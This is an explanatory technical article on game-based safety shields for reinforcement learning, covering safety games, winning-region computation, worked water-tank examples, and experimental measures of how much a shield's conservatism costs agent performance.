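# Environment Assumptions and Overcaution in Game-Based Safety Shields

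## What is a game-based shield, and who is its opponent?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what followed. Over many repetitions it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward. This procedure does not guarantee that the agent behaves safely while it learns. The agent learns which actions do damage partly by trying them, and a penalty in the reward makes it less likely to choose a dangerous action but does not rule that action out.

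A shield is a component that restricts or overrides the agent's actions so that the system never breaks a stated safety rule. A safety rule, in the technical sense, says that some bad thing never happens, so any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The tank never overflows" is a safety rule, but "the drone eventually reaches its destination" is not, because however long the drone has flown without arriving, it could still arrive later.

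The idea comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed generating a small extra circuit to enforce a few critical properties of designs too complex to verify in full. Its example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may respond to car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, but the shield enforces only three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a phase of red for both. The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs, and changes an output only when leaving it alone would break a rule. The paper calls enforcing the rules "correctness" and changing outputs only when necessary "minimum interference".

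*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) credits them with the word "shielding", but the idea is older. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, places shields within supervisory control theory, a framework from the 1980s in which a high-level controller can disable some actions of the controllers below it.

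In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) attached a shield to a learning agent and tested it on several tasks. The shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the agent and replace any unsafe action it chooses. Either way, the shield does not depend on how the agent learns. It does need a model of the environment, because checking only the immediate effect of an action is not enough. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, and a shield that looked only one step ahead would intervene too late to stop it.

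### The safety game

The shield's foresight comes from solving a safety game. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026), a safety game has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A and, for every state s and action a, a non-empty set T(s, a) of possible next states. A subset F of the states is safe. On each turn, in state s, the agent picks an action a, and then the environment picks the next state from T(s, a). The agent wins if the play stays in F forever and loses if it ever leaves F.

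The agent in this game represents the learner, but it pursues only safety and never makes a mistake, whereas the learner may be untrained and choose actions at random. Solving the game identifies the states from which such an agent could keep the system safe. The shield then allows the learner only those actions after which this agent could still keep the system safe.

The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. To compute it, start with all the safe states. Delete every state in which each action has at least one environment move leading outside the current set. Those deletions may ruin other states, whose only way out ran through the deleted ones, so go round again, and stop when a pass deletes nothing. In symbols:

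W₀ = F

Wᵢ₊₁ = { s ∈ Wᵢ : some action a has T(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ }

Since the graph is finite, the shrinking sequence eventually stops changing at some set W. This W is the largest fixed point, where a fixed point is a set that another pass leaves unchanged. The shield uses the largest one because the empty set is also a fixed point and would make a useless shield. The running time grows linearly with the size of the graph, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

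In a state s of the winning region W, the shield permits an action a exactly when T(s, a) ⊆ W, meaning that every possible environment move leads to a state in W. Every state in W has at least one permitted action, because the procedure deletes states that have none, so the shield always leaves the agent a move. If the starting state lies outside W, no shield can give the guarantee.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second and a closed one lets in nothing, while demand removes between 0 and 1 litre per second. The agent controls neither the demand nor the exact inflow. To limit wear on the valve, each setting must last at least three seconds.

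A state of this tank consists of a level from 1 to 99 in whole litres, a valve position, and the number of further whole seconds (0, 1 or 2) the valve must hold that position, which gives 594 safe states. The first pass deletes the states at level 1 in which the valve must stay closed for at least another second, since a litre of demand would empty the tank. It also deletes the states at levels 98 and 99 in which the valve must stay open for at least another second. The second pass deletes the state at level 2 with two more closed seconds to go, because a litre of demand leads to a state deleted in the first pass. It also deletes the states at levels 96 and 97 with two more open seconds to go, because they too can lead to deleted states. The third pass deletes nothing, for a total of nine deleted states.

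Ruling out nine states also restricts what the agent may do in many others. The shield blocks closing an open valve at 3 litres because one second of full demand could lower the level to 2 while the valve must stay closed for two more seconds. It also blocks opening a closed valve at 94 litres because the level could reach 96 after one second while the valve must stay open for two more. The agent may close the valve only at 4 litres or more and open it only at 93 or less, the same thresholds Alshiekh and colleagues give for their shield. Opening the valve at 94 litres would cause an overflow after three seconds only if the inflow ran at its maximum and nobody drew any water throughout that time.

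Cano and colleagues call the strategy that allows every permitted action "maximally permissive" because it contains every other winning strategy. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, builds its shields from the same strategy and notes that the original shielding papers did too. In this sense, a game-based shield interferes as little as possible given the model. To prove minimum interference, Alshiekh and colleagues suppose that the shield blocks an action, then construct another environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, in which the action leads to a violation with non-zero probability whatever the learner does next. But the blocked action might have been harmless in the environment the agent actually faces.

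### Other agents, chance and missing detail

"Environment" in the game means everything the agent does not control. This includes the choices of other agents, chance, and detail that somebody left out when simplifying the model. The tank has all three. Demand depends on people turning taps. The exact inflow depends on water pressure, which an engineer could describe with a probability distribution. A model in whole litres cannot represent a second in which 0.4 litres leave the tank, so it allows two successors, one with the level unchanged and one with the level a litre lower. This ambiguity comes from rounding rather than from choice or chance.

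In the game, a single opponent controls all of this. This is easy to picture when the opponent stands for another agent. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the learner flies a delivery drone through a grid of buildings that it shares with a second drone. The shield comes from a game in which the second drone tries to cause a collision.

The same article converts a Markov decision process into a game. A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, attaches a probability to each outcome of an action. In one cell of the article's grid, a drone flying north reaches free air with probability p, and the wind pushes it into a building with probability 1 − p. The conversion removes these probabilities and lets the environment choose the outcome, so it makes no difference whether 1 − p is one half or one in a million. Flying east from that cell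 can also end in the building, so the cell counts as dangerous and is excluded from the winning region.

Less obviously, the opponent also controls the detail lost whenever a modeller replaces a continuous quantity with a finite grid. Brorholt and colleagues study, among other systems, a bouncing ball that the agent has to keep in motion by hitting it. They divide the ball's possible heights and speeds into small regions and let region B follow region A if at least one exact state in A can lead to at least one exact state in B. The opponent picks B, which settles both the ball's exact state in A and how much speed it lost in its last bounce, a random quantity in the original model. *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* (Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard method in the same way, with a single "very powerful" player choosing the true state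 inside the grid cell and the disturbance that acts on it.

This treatment is justified because the opponent's options include whatever the real system does. A strategy that beats the opponent on the grid is therefore also safe in the original system, as Brorholt and colleagues prove. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (2012) describes the general way to simplify a game soundly by giving the agent fewer moves and its opponent more.

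The extra moves can determine whether a shield exists. For comparison with their own method, Brorholt and colleagues also computed the ball's game with a tool called JuliaReach, which errs on the side of including too many successors. When the tool used a time step of 0.001 in its calculation, there was a shield, but with a step of 0.002 it classed the ball's starting state as unsafe and there was none. The ball, the rule and the grid were the same in both runs, and some of the moves available to the opponent in the run it won came from numerical error.

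Merging everything into one player also allows the worst cases to coincide. In the tank, demand can peak just when pressure is lowest and the rounding error is least favourable, and this can happen every time. *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems* (2019) describes the usual adversary as a combination of outside disturbance and discretisation error, then separates the two because random noise will not keep combining with the discretisation error in the worst way forever. *How Good Is a Strategy in a Game With Nature?* (Carayol and Serre, 2020) likewise separates a hostile environment, such as a user who may do anything, from a third player called Nature, which is unpredictable but not hostile. The single opponent in the ordinary safety game is therefore a modelling choice, and other games are available but require more computation.

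### Who moves first

Game definitions also differ in who moves first. In the game above, the agent moves and the environment responds. In Bloem and colleagues' game, the environment moves first, which suits their traffic light example because the circuit reads the emergency signal before setting the lamps.

An agent that sees the environment's move before acting can do at least as well as one that has to act first. An agent that moves first needs a single action that works against every environment move, while one that moves second can use a different action for each move, as long as every move has one that works. If a single action works against every move, the agent that moves second can use it too, ignoring what it saw.

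The converse fails, and Ehlers (2011), in *Experimental Aspects of Synthesis*, gives a simple example in which the output must always equal the input of the same step. A system that sees the input first can copy it, but one that must answer first has to guess, and a hostile environment can make every guess wrong. The two versions are named after types of automaton, Mealy when the system sees the input first and Moore when it does not. A specification is realizable if some strategy satisfies it against every allowed environment, and Filippidis, Murray and Holzmann (2016), in *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis*, note that more specifications are realizable in the Mealy version. Of the four publicly available synthesis tools that Ehlers compared, Anzu used the Mealy version while Lily and Acacia used the Moore version, so the same specification could have a solution in one tool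 and none in another.

In the tank example, the agent would move after the environment if a meter on the outlet showed the next second's demand before the agent set the valve. The permitted actions would then depend on both the state and the reading, as in the classical construction set out in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023). Suppose the level is 3, the valve is open and free to move, and the meter shows zero. Closing the valve is now safe, because the level stays at 3 for the first second and falls to 1 at worst over the next two, and the valve can open again in time. At level 2 the agent still may not close the valve, because the meter doesn't show demand for the two seconds after this one.

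So the meter lets the agent close at a level one litre lower in those seconds when nobody draws water. The real system must also have the meter and deliver its reading in time. If the game lets the agent see the demand first but the real controller gets the reading a second late, the shield will permit closing at 3 litres based on an outdated reading, and the tank can run dry.

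## Why treat every environment choice as hostile, and what does it cost?

Treating taps, wind and rounding errors as a hostile opponent means the safety guarantee depends on very little knowledge of the real environment and has a short proof.

### What the guarantee needs

The system never leaves the safe states if it starts in the winning region W, the shield always knows the current state, and whenever the agent takes an action a in a state s, the real next state is in the model's set T(s, a).

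To see why, suppose the current state s is in W. The shield permits only actions a with T(s, a) ⊆ W. The real next state belongs to T(s, a), so it is also in W, and the same holds at every later step. Since every state in W is safe, the system never reaches an unsafe one.

The proof holds whatever policy the learner follows and however the environment makes its choices. The environment may choose at random, follow a timetable, or react to everything the learner has done so far. It may even be another agent that is trying to help. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that this is useful in practice because there may not be enough data to estimate the probabilities. To shield a household water tank, an engineer needs to know how much water the pipes can carry away in a second, but not how often people take showers.

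Alshiekh and colleagues set a demanding condition: the model must accept every sequence of observations and actions that the real process can produce. It can still be far simpler than the process, with finitely many states where the process has infinitely many. In their game, the agent wins automatically once the observations depart from the model. They therefore prove that a violation can happen only after the environment has done something the model rules out. The shield guarantees nothing after that point.

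Identifying the current state can also be a problem. A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but the drone may still hit a building that its camera fails to recognise.

### Adding moves never helps the agent

A missing environment move can void the guarantee, so a careful modeller may want to include every conceivable move. However, adding moves can shrink the winning region and the set of permitted actions, but never enlarge them.

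To prove this, take two models with the same states, actions and safe set F. Let T(s, a) be the set of possible next states in the smaller model and T′(s, a) the set in the larger one, with T(s, a) ⊆ T′(s, a) for every state and action. Let Wᵢ and W′ᵢ be the sets that remain in the smaller and larger models after i passes of the deletion procedure. The procedure starts from F in both models, so W₀ = W′₀ = F.

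Now suppose that W′ᵢ ⊆ Wᵢ, and take any state s in W′ᵢ₊₁. This state lies in W′ᵢ and hence in Wᵢ, and it has some action a with T′(s, a) ⊆ W′ᵢ. Therefore

T(s, a) ⊆ T′(s, a) ⊆ W′ᵢ ⊆ Wᵢ

and s survives the same pass in the smaller model. By induction W′ᵢ ⊆ Wᵢ after every pass, so the final winning regions satisfy W′ ⊆ W. The same argument covers actions. If the larger model's shield permits a in s, then T(s, a) ⊆ T′(s, a) ⊆ W′ ⊆ W, so the smaller model's shield permits it as well.

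*On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* (Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues, 2021) keeps a controller fixed and adds transitions to the model of its environment. The extra transitions can create new runs of the system but cannot remove old ones. So a controller that is safe in the larger model is also safe in the smaller one, and the agent has at least as many safe strategies in the smaller model.

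The result does not establish how much the winning region shrinks. One extra environment move may leave it unchanged or may leave the agent with no safe state.

### A ten-litre tank

A small version of the water tank shows both. It holds ten litres, and its level is measured in whole litres. At each step the agent can either open the inlet, which adds 2 litres, or close it, which adds nothing. The household then draws d litres, where d is any whole number from 0 to D. The level must be from 1 to 9, but only after the draw. From level s, opening leads to s + 2 − d and closing leads to s − d.

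Nine safe levels and two actions make 18 level-action pairs. A safety game has exactly one maximally permissive strategy, as *Towards Responsible AI* notes, and it depends only on the current state. The number of permitted pairs is therefore fixed for each model.

With D = 1, opening can raise the level by 2 if nobody draws water, so opening is safe at 7 or below. Closing can lower the level by 1, so closing is safe at 2 or above. Every level has at least one safe action, so the first pass deletes nothing and all nine levels are winning. The shield permits opening at seven levels and closing at eight.

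With D = 2, opening is still safe at level 7 or below, because a draw of 2 only cancels the inflow. Closing can now lower the level by 2, so it is safe only at 3 or above. All nine levels are still winning, and closing at level 2 is the only pair the shield no longer permits.

| Largest draw D | Winning levels | Opening permitted at | Closing permitted at | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
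| 1 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 7 | 2 to 9 | 15 of 18 |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 7 | 3 to 9 | 14 of 18 |
| 3 | none | none | none | 0 of 18 |

With D = 3, level 1 is no longer safe, since a draw of 3 takes it to 0 even with the inlet open. Deleting level 1 makes level 2 unsafe for the same reason, and the deletions continue upwards:

| Pass | Levels left before the pass | Levels deleted | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 1 | Opening can lead to 0 |
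| 2 | 2 to 9 | 2 | Opening can lead to 1 |
| 3 | 3 to 9 | 3 | Opening can lead to 2 |
| 4 | 4 to 9 | 4 | Opening can lead to 3 |
| 5 | 5 to 9 | 5 | Opening can lead to 4 |
| 6 | 6 to 9 | 6 and 8 | From 6, opening can lead to 5. From 8, closing can lead to 5 and opening to 10 |
| 7 | 7 and 9 | 7 and 9 | From 7, opening can lead to 6. From 9, closing can lead to 6 and opening to 11 |

At levels 1 to 7, closing the inlet does not prevent a violation, because a draw of 3 then takes the level 2 litres lower than it would with the inlet open. The pass number is the number of steps within which the environment can force a violation, so an agent starting at level 7 or 9 can delay a violation for up to seven steps.

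Raising D from 1 to 2 removed one permitted pair, and raising it from 2 to 3 removed all the others. With D = 3, the environment can win with a constant draw. If the household draws 3 litres at every step, the tank runs dry or overflows whatever the agent does, and knowing all the draws in advance would only delay the failure.

A larger tank would not help. With safe levels from 1 to 999, the level still falls by at least a litre per step when the household always draws 3, so the winning region is empty. Emptying that tank from near the top would take almost a thousand maximal draws in a row, but the safety game has no time limit, so a violation after a thousand steps counts the same as one after a single step.

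Control theorists have studied the same threshold in continuous systems. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, ask how large a disturbance has to be before no controller can keep a linear system inside a target set. They use the same backward procedure as the safety game, and they derive formulas for a disturbance size that is certain to leave it with an empty set. In one dimension, suppose the state changes by

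x′ = λx + u + w

where the controller picks u between −c and c, the disturbance w lies between −q and q, and x has to stay between −r and r. The number λ is the factor by which a deviation from zero grows or shrinks in one step if nothing else acts on it. Provided that λr > c, no controller can succeed in either of these cases:

- λ ≥ 1 and q > c/λ
- 0 < λ < 1 and q > c + (1 − λ)r

The size r of the safe range matters only when λ < 1. Such a system returns towards zero by itself, and more strongly the further it has strayed, so a wider safe range allows a larger disturbance. A tank's capacity makes no difference because its level stays the same when no water flows, which means λ = 1. When λ > 1, a disturbance can push the system out of the safe range even if it is weaker than the control, because the controller can correct it only one step later, after it has grown by the factor λ. If deviations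 grow by a quarter per step (λ = 1.25), a disturbance of more than four fifths of the control's strength can do this.

A modeller who adds a safety margin to the disturbance may therefore see almost no effect until the margin crosses the threshold. Cano and colleagues avoid the problem in their example of a car between two walls by making the largest disturbance smaller than the largest displacement the controller can choose. If the road is wide enough, the controller can then keep the car off the walls from every position between them.

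### When the model leaves out a move

Leaving environment moves out of the model makes the shield too permissive. The shield for D = 1 permits closing the inlet at level 2 because, in the model, the level falls to 1 at worst, but the tank will be empty if the household draws 2 litres.

This shield permits fifteen pairs, and closing at level 2 is the only one that a draw of 2 can turn into a violation. It is also the only difference between the shields for D = 1 and D = 2. Blocking this pair restricts the agent for no benefit if real draws never exceed 1, but permitting it makes the tank unsafe if they sometimes reach 2. D is an input to the calculation, so solving the game cannot show which is the case.

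In their 2023 work on hybrid systems, Brorholt and colleagues ran into both kinds of error. Listing the environment's moves exactly often takes too much computation, so they estimated the list by simulation. They started simulations from evenly spaced points in each region of the grid and listed a move if it occurred in at least one simulation, a method that can miss moves.

Each shield for the bouncing ball ran for a million episodes with an agent that chose its actions at random. On a grid with regions of width 0.02, these tests found an unsafe run with two sample points per dimension, because the sparser sampling had left out moves that mattered. They found none with four or more points.

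They also built shields for a converter that turns 10 volts into 15 and has to keep its output within half a volt of the target. On their coarsest grid, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield, and tests found no violation. Sampling three or four points found more possible moves, and these made the converter's starting state unsafe in the game, so there was no shield. A finer grid made a shield possible again. The moves that sparse sampling missed were a real danger for the ball, but for the converter, counting them eliminated a shield that had shown no fault in testing.

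Meira-Góes and colleagues describe a case with two drones at a building. One patrols, and the other wants to gather information without ever sharing a location with the patrol. In the model, the patrol always flies clockwise. One safe controller keeps the second drone at a single location most of the time, with an occasional trip when the patrol is far away. Another follows two steps behind the patrol. Both are safe in the model, but if the patrol turns round, only the first controller is still safe.

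A maximally permissive shield would let a learner do either, because it allows every strategy that wins in the model. Its only margin for unmodelled moves is whatever the modeller built into the environment. A learner might happen to stay well away from the patrol, but the shield would not require it to.

### Three forms of cost

Conservatism can show up as blocked actions, excluded starting states or an empty winning region.

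Blocked actions are the mildest form of overcaution. The shield exists and the system runs, but the agent has fewer choices than it could safely have. For example, in a household that never draws more than 1 litre, the D = 2 shield blocks the agent from closing the inlet at level 2, although doing so would be harmless.

A starting state that is safe now is still excluded if it lies outside the winning region. In the hot-water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues, level 2 is excluded when the valve must stay closed for two more seconds, even though with low demand the level would hold until the valve could open.

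Not every exclusion is overcautious, though. Cano and colleagues consider rules that limit a car's acceleration as well as its position. A position near a wall may be safe for a slow car, but a car approaching the wall at high speed cannot stop in time without exceeding the acceleration limit. The limit applies to the car's actual motion, whatever causes it, so even a favourable disturbance could not save the fast car. Excluding that state therefore rules out no safe behaviour.

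When the winning region is empty, as in the tank with D = 3, no shield exists for any starting state. A system that always starts in the same state also has no shield if that state is outside the winning region. The converter had a fixed starting state, so it would not have helped if other states had remained in its winning region.

Designers find out about excluded starting states and empty regions as soon as they solve the game. Blocked actions are harder to notice because the shield still works and the agent just performs less well than it could. To find out whether a blocked action was dangerous, someone has to compare the model with the environment's actual behavior.

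### Hostile opponent or coarse model?

Overcaution can have two causes, which call for different remedies. The opponent may make real moves in an order that never occurs, or the model may be too coarse to separate safe states from unsafe ones.

For the hostile opponent, suppose the household in the tank example with D = 3 sometimes draws 3 litres to fill a bath, but never draws more than 1 litre in the next step. An agent that starts at level 5 can then keep the level from 3 to 7 forever by opening the inlet at 5 or below and closing it at 6 or above. The level reaches 3 only right after a draw of 3, and the next draw is small enough for the inlet to raise it again.

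The game has no winning state, even though the household sometimes makes every draw in the model and the levels are exact. The opponent may draw 3 at every step because the model lists the possible draws for a single step but does not limit sequences of draws. A modeller can add a rule about past draws, as a later section explains. The game also does not account for how unlikely a long run of large draws would be if demand were random.

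*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same difficulty with sensors that rarely fail. Leaving the failures out of the model is too optimistic. But if the model allows a sensor to fail at any step, the worst case is that it fails at every step, and a shield that must handle this is too restrictive to be useful.

The coarse-model example gives the opponent no choice. The household draws exactly 1 litre at every step, so opening the inlet raises the level by 1 and closing it lowers the level by 1. With exact levels, the shield permits opening at 8 or below and closing at 2 or above, which is 16 of the 18 level-action pairs.

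Now suppose the model divides the levels into three bands, 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9, and the shield must treat all levels in a band alike. It must block closing throughout the lowest band, because the level might be 1, and opening throughout the highest, because the level might be 9. All three bands are still winning, but the shield permits only 12 level-action pairs. It now blocks closing at levels 2 and 3 and opening at levels 7 and 8, all of which are harmless. With a single band from 1 to 9, neither action is safe and the winning region is empty, even though the household behaves predictably.

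Merging levels into a coarse model has the same effect as giving the environment extra moves. When the true level is 3, the environment may act as if it were 1. The real system may therefore have a shield even when the coarse model has none.

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more striking example. A point moves around the origin at a constant distance, with a round obstacle in the middle. There is only one action and no randomness, so neither player has a real choice, and a point that starts outside the obstacle's radius never touches it. Yet when the paper divides the plane into square cells of side 1 and solves the game, every cell is unsafe. Each cell contains points at several distances from the origin, and one step spreads them over several other cells. The opponent can choose a new position within the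 cell at each step, and so drift inwards, which the real point cannot do.

They then described the same points by angle and distance from the origin. Each cell in this grid covers a narrow range of distances, and a point's distance never changes, so no cell outside the obstacle leads to one that touches it. The procedure therefore deleted only the cells that touched the obstacle at the start. They note that a finer square grid might also have worked, but fine grids require much more computation. In the bouncing ball model, halving the width of the regions raised their number from 900,000 to 3.6 million. Across three case studies, a well-chosen change of coordinates reduced the computation needed for shield synthesis by several orders of magnitude.

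If a finer or better-aligned grid restores an action or a starting state, the coarse model caused its removal. Whole litres already describe the ten-litre tank with D = 3 exactly, so a finer grid would not help. The agent can win only with a stronger inlet, a weaker safety rule, or a restriction on what the household may draw.

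## How much performance do shields cost in experiments?

Researchers mainly measure how much a shield hurts performance by the share of state-action pairs it blocks, how often it overrides the agent, or how much it changes the agent's return (the total reward the agent collects). The same shield can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### What the measures count

If the household in the ten-litre tank example always draws exactly 1 litre, and the agent pays for heating in proportion to the water level, a lower level is cheaper. Under the shield for D = 1, the agent does best by opening the inlet at level 1 and closing it at level 2, which gives an average level of 1.5. The shield for D = 2 blocks closing at level 2, so the best the agent can do is alternate between levels 2 and 3, which gives an average of 2.5. The heating bill rises by two thirds, although the second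 shield blocks only one more of the 18 level-action pairs. If the agent were rewarded for keeping the level high, it would alternate between levels 7 and 8 under either shield, and the extra block would not reduce its reward.

The share of blocked pairs does not reflect this difference because it weights every pair equally, whether or not a good policy would use it. It also counts harmless pairs together with dangerous ones.

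The intervention rate takes the agent's behaviour into account. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) gives a formal definition, which in slightly simplified notation is

IR = E[ 1(π(s) ∉ P(s)) ], with s drawn from d

Here π(s) is the action the agent proposes in state s, P(s) is the set of permitted actions, and d is the distribution of states the agent visits while the shield is active. The function 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so IR is the share of steps on which the agent proposes a blocked action.

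An agent that learned to run the tank without a shield proposes closing the inlet at level 2. The D = 2 shield opens it instead, the level rises to 3, the agent closes the inlet, and the level returns to 2. The shield therefore intervenes on every second step. An agent that trained under the shield has learned to open the inlet at level 2, so it never triggers an intervention. Both agents have an average level of 2.5, so their heating bills are the same despite the different intervention rates.

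A high rate is also ambiguous, because either a reckless agent or an overcautious shield can produce it. The 2026 paper treats it as a sign of misalignment between shield and agent.

Return measures performance directly, but it needs the right baseline. If the shield's model covers everything the real environment does, then

best return of any policy ≥ best return of any safe policy ≥ best return under the shield

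A shielded agent can lose performance to the safety rule itself and to the shield's overcaution. Comparing an agent with a shield to one without combines both losses with any differences in how well each agent learned. To separate the two losses, an experimenter needs to know the best safe policy in the real environment.

None of these measures covers cases where no shield exists, as happened with Brorholt and colleagues' converter on a coarse grid. Published performance figures come from cases where the agent could win the game.

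### Early experiments

Larsen, Mikučionis and Taankvist combined a safety game with learning in *Safe and Optimal Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015). One car follows another and must stay more than 5 units behind it. Once a second, each car accelerates, brakes or holds its speed, and the rear car chooses first. In the game, the front car tries to cause a crash.

Aalborg University's web page *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control* reports that a car choosing its actions at random came too close to the car in front within 100 seconds in about 85% of runs. Simulations of the strategy from the safety game showed no crashes. However, that strategy let the car stay safe by falling far behind or driving backwards, and the average distance after 100 seconds was 138. A learner that chose among the permitted actions to keep the distance small reduced the average to 24.

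So much improvement was possible because assuming a hostile front car reduces performance more in some states than in others. When the gap is closing, the smallest safe distance grows with the square of the closing speed. The learner kept the difference between the two cars' speeds between −4 and 4, down from a range of −22 to 30, so it rarely entered states that require a large gap. The example does not include a car optimised without the safety strategy, so it is unclear how much closer than 24 such a car would have followed.

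Two years later, Alshiekh and colleagues compared learners with and without a shield. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall. One grid also had bombs, on which the robot was not allowed to stay for more than two steps in a row, and the other had an opponent circling the centre. Only unshielded robots collected negative rewards, and shielded robots tended to learn faster. In a driving task, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*, a shield that enforced two rules about when to surface left performance unchanged. In a maze game modelled on Pac-Man, the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode onwards.

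These results are weak evidence about overcaution. The shields for both grid worlds were built from a precise model of the environment, so they could block few harmless actions. The hot-water tank is more informative because its shield allows for the worst combination of inflow and demand. Learners reached an optimal policy both with and without the shield, and much sooner with it, so the shield's caution did not lower the best attainable return. However, that result depends on the energy use that Alshiekh and colleagues assigned to each water level. Their shield prevents the agent from closing an open valve below 4 litres, which could matter if the level that used the least energy were 1 or 2 litres.

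The second grid world shows that return also depends on how the shield and the learner exchange information. All runs used the same safety rule and the same model behind the shield. In some runs, the robot submitted one action at a time. In others, it submitted a ranked list of three, and the shield carried out the first safe one. The robot could then update its estimates for the rejected actions as well as the one it took, making up to four updates per step. Only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the optimal path, and the others settled on worse paths.

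### Training under a shield or adding one afterwards

Brorholt and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2023, on the bouncing ball, the converter, a random walk, an oil pump and a version of the cruise control task. They trained some agents under the shield and others without it, then tested the second group both with and without a shield. They penalized the second group during training by 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each safety violation. They repeated each training run ten times and evaluated every result on 1,000 simulated runs.

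Overall, unshielded agents trained with small penalties for unsafe behaviour had the lowest average cost, but they violated the safety rule. Larger penalties made violations rarer but did not rule them out. Brorholt and colleagues left the training penalty out of the final cost, so an unshielded agent could lower that cost by behaving dangerously. Its advantage over a shielded agent therefore reflects the performance lost by following the safety rule as well as any lost to overcaution.

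Agents that trained under the shield did better than agents that received it afterwards. An agent that trains without a shield may learn a plan that relies on unsafe actions, and the shield then disrupts the plan without replacing it with a better one. The cruise control task shows how large the difference can be. When the shield overrides an action, it often has several safe replacements to choose from, and Brorholt and colleagues tested different ways of choosing:

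| Use of the shield in cruise control | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Added after training, random safe replacement | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Added after training, replacement minimises interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Added after training, replacement minimises cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Added after training, replacement follows the agent's preferences | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Active during training | 6,912 | not applicable |

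Compared with choosing replacement actions at random, choosing them to minimise interventions reduced interventions by 15% but raised the cost by 4%. Choosing them to minimise cost reduced the cost by 5% but raised interventions by 29%. Training under the shield reduced the cost by 39%, far more than any replacement rule did, even though the assumptions about the front car never changed.

In the experiments in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found that a lower intervention rate often went with a higher reward. They trained agents to stabilise an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. They compared three ways of enforcing safety: replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, moving it to the nearest safe action, and letting the agent choose only from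 safe actions.

The two findings are compatible. Krasowski and colleagues compared agents that learned with the safety mechanism in place, and an agent that has learned to avoid unsafe situations will usually need fewer corrections. Brorholt and colleagues changed only the corrections applied to an already trained agent. Fewer corrections may be a sign of good learning, but trying to reduce their number can still worsen performance.

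Replacing unsafe actions gave the best average performance on the quadrotor. Adding a small penalty whenever the safety mechanism changed an action improved the results, and these agents outperformed the average of the unshielded ones. In Alshiekh and colleagues' second grid world, by contrast, penalties led to worse paths. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty may need careful tuning in other tasks, or may not work at all.

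All three methods used the same set of safe states, computed to withstand any disturbance within fixed bounds. The experiment drew the actual disturbances at random from within those bounds. The quadrotor therefore faced milder disturbances than the worst case its safe set allowed for, but the experiment did not include a less cautious set for comparison.

### Why return can rise while the best attainable return falls

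A shield can only remove policies. The best return among the remaining policies is therefore at most the best return among all of them, provided that both totals use the same rewards. But learners rarely find the best policy, and their return after a given amount of training is

return = best attainable return − shortfall from incomplete learning

The same shield can improve an agent's return in a short experiment and reduce it in a long one, because it may lower both the best attainable return and the agent's shortfall from it. Suppose a shield reduces the best attainable return from 100 to 95, and the shortfall after a short training run from 30 to 10. After that run, the shielded agent earns 85 and the unshielded one 70. If both train until the shortfall disappears, the shielded agent earns 95 and the unshielded one 100.

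The shortfall can shrink because the agent no longer loses reward to crashes while exploring. Krasowski and colleagues add that the agent has fewer actions to try, which can speed up learning, but they also note that an agent that explores unsafe actions may learn more about how its environment behaves. In their experiments, agents with a safety mechanism started with higher rewards and converged at least about as fast as those without one.

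Longer training does not always reveal a cost. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies probabilistic shields for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. The shielded methods did better than the unshielded ones with little data and equally well with more data. The shields still allowed near-optimal policies in those tasks.

### Measurements from 2026

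In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an agent's behaviour a classical shield allows. In their models, only chance determines what follows an action, but the classical shield treats chance as an adversary.

The experiments used a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out, and a delivery drone in a smaller and a larger grid. Each task had a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained with rewards that favoured safe choices, and a random agent that chose among the available actions with equal probability.

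| Task | Agent | Probability of a violation without a shield | Actions the classical shield allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Greedy | 12.5% | 2.0% |
| Corridor | Timid | 12.5% | 2.0% |
| Corridor | Random | 73.3% | 11.6% |
| Battery | Greedy | 47.9% | 77.1% |
| Battery | Timid | 6.3% | 98.1% |
| Battery | Random | 13.1% | 79.8% |
| Drone, smaller grid | Greedy | 24.0% | 20.7% |
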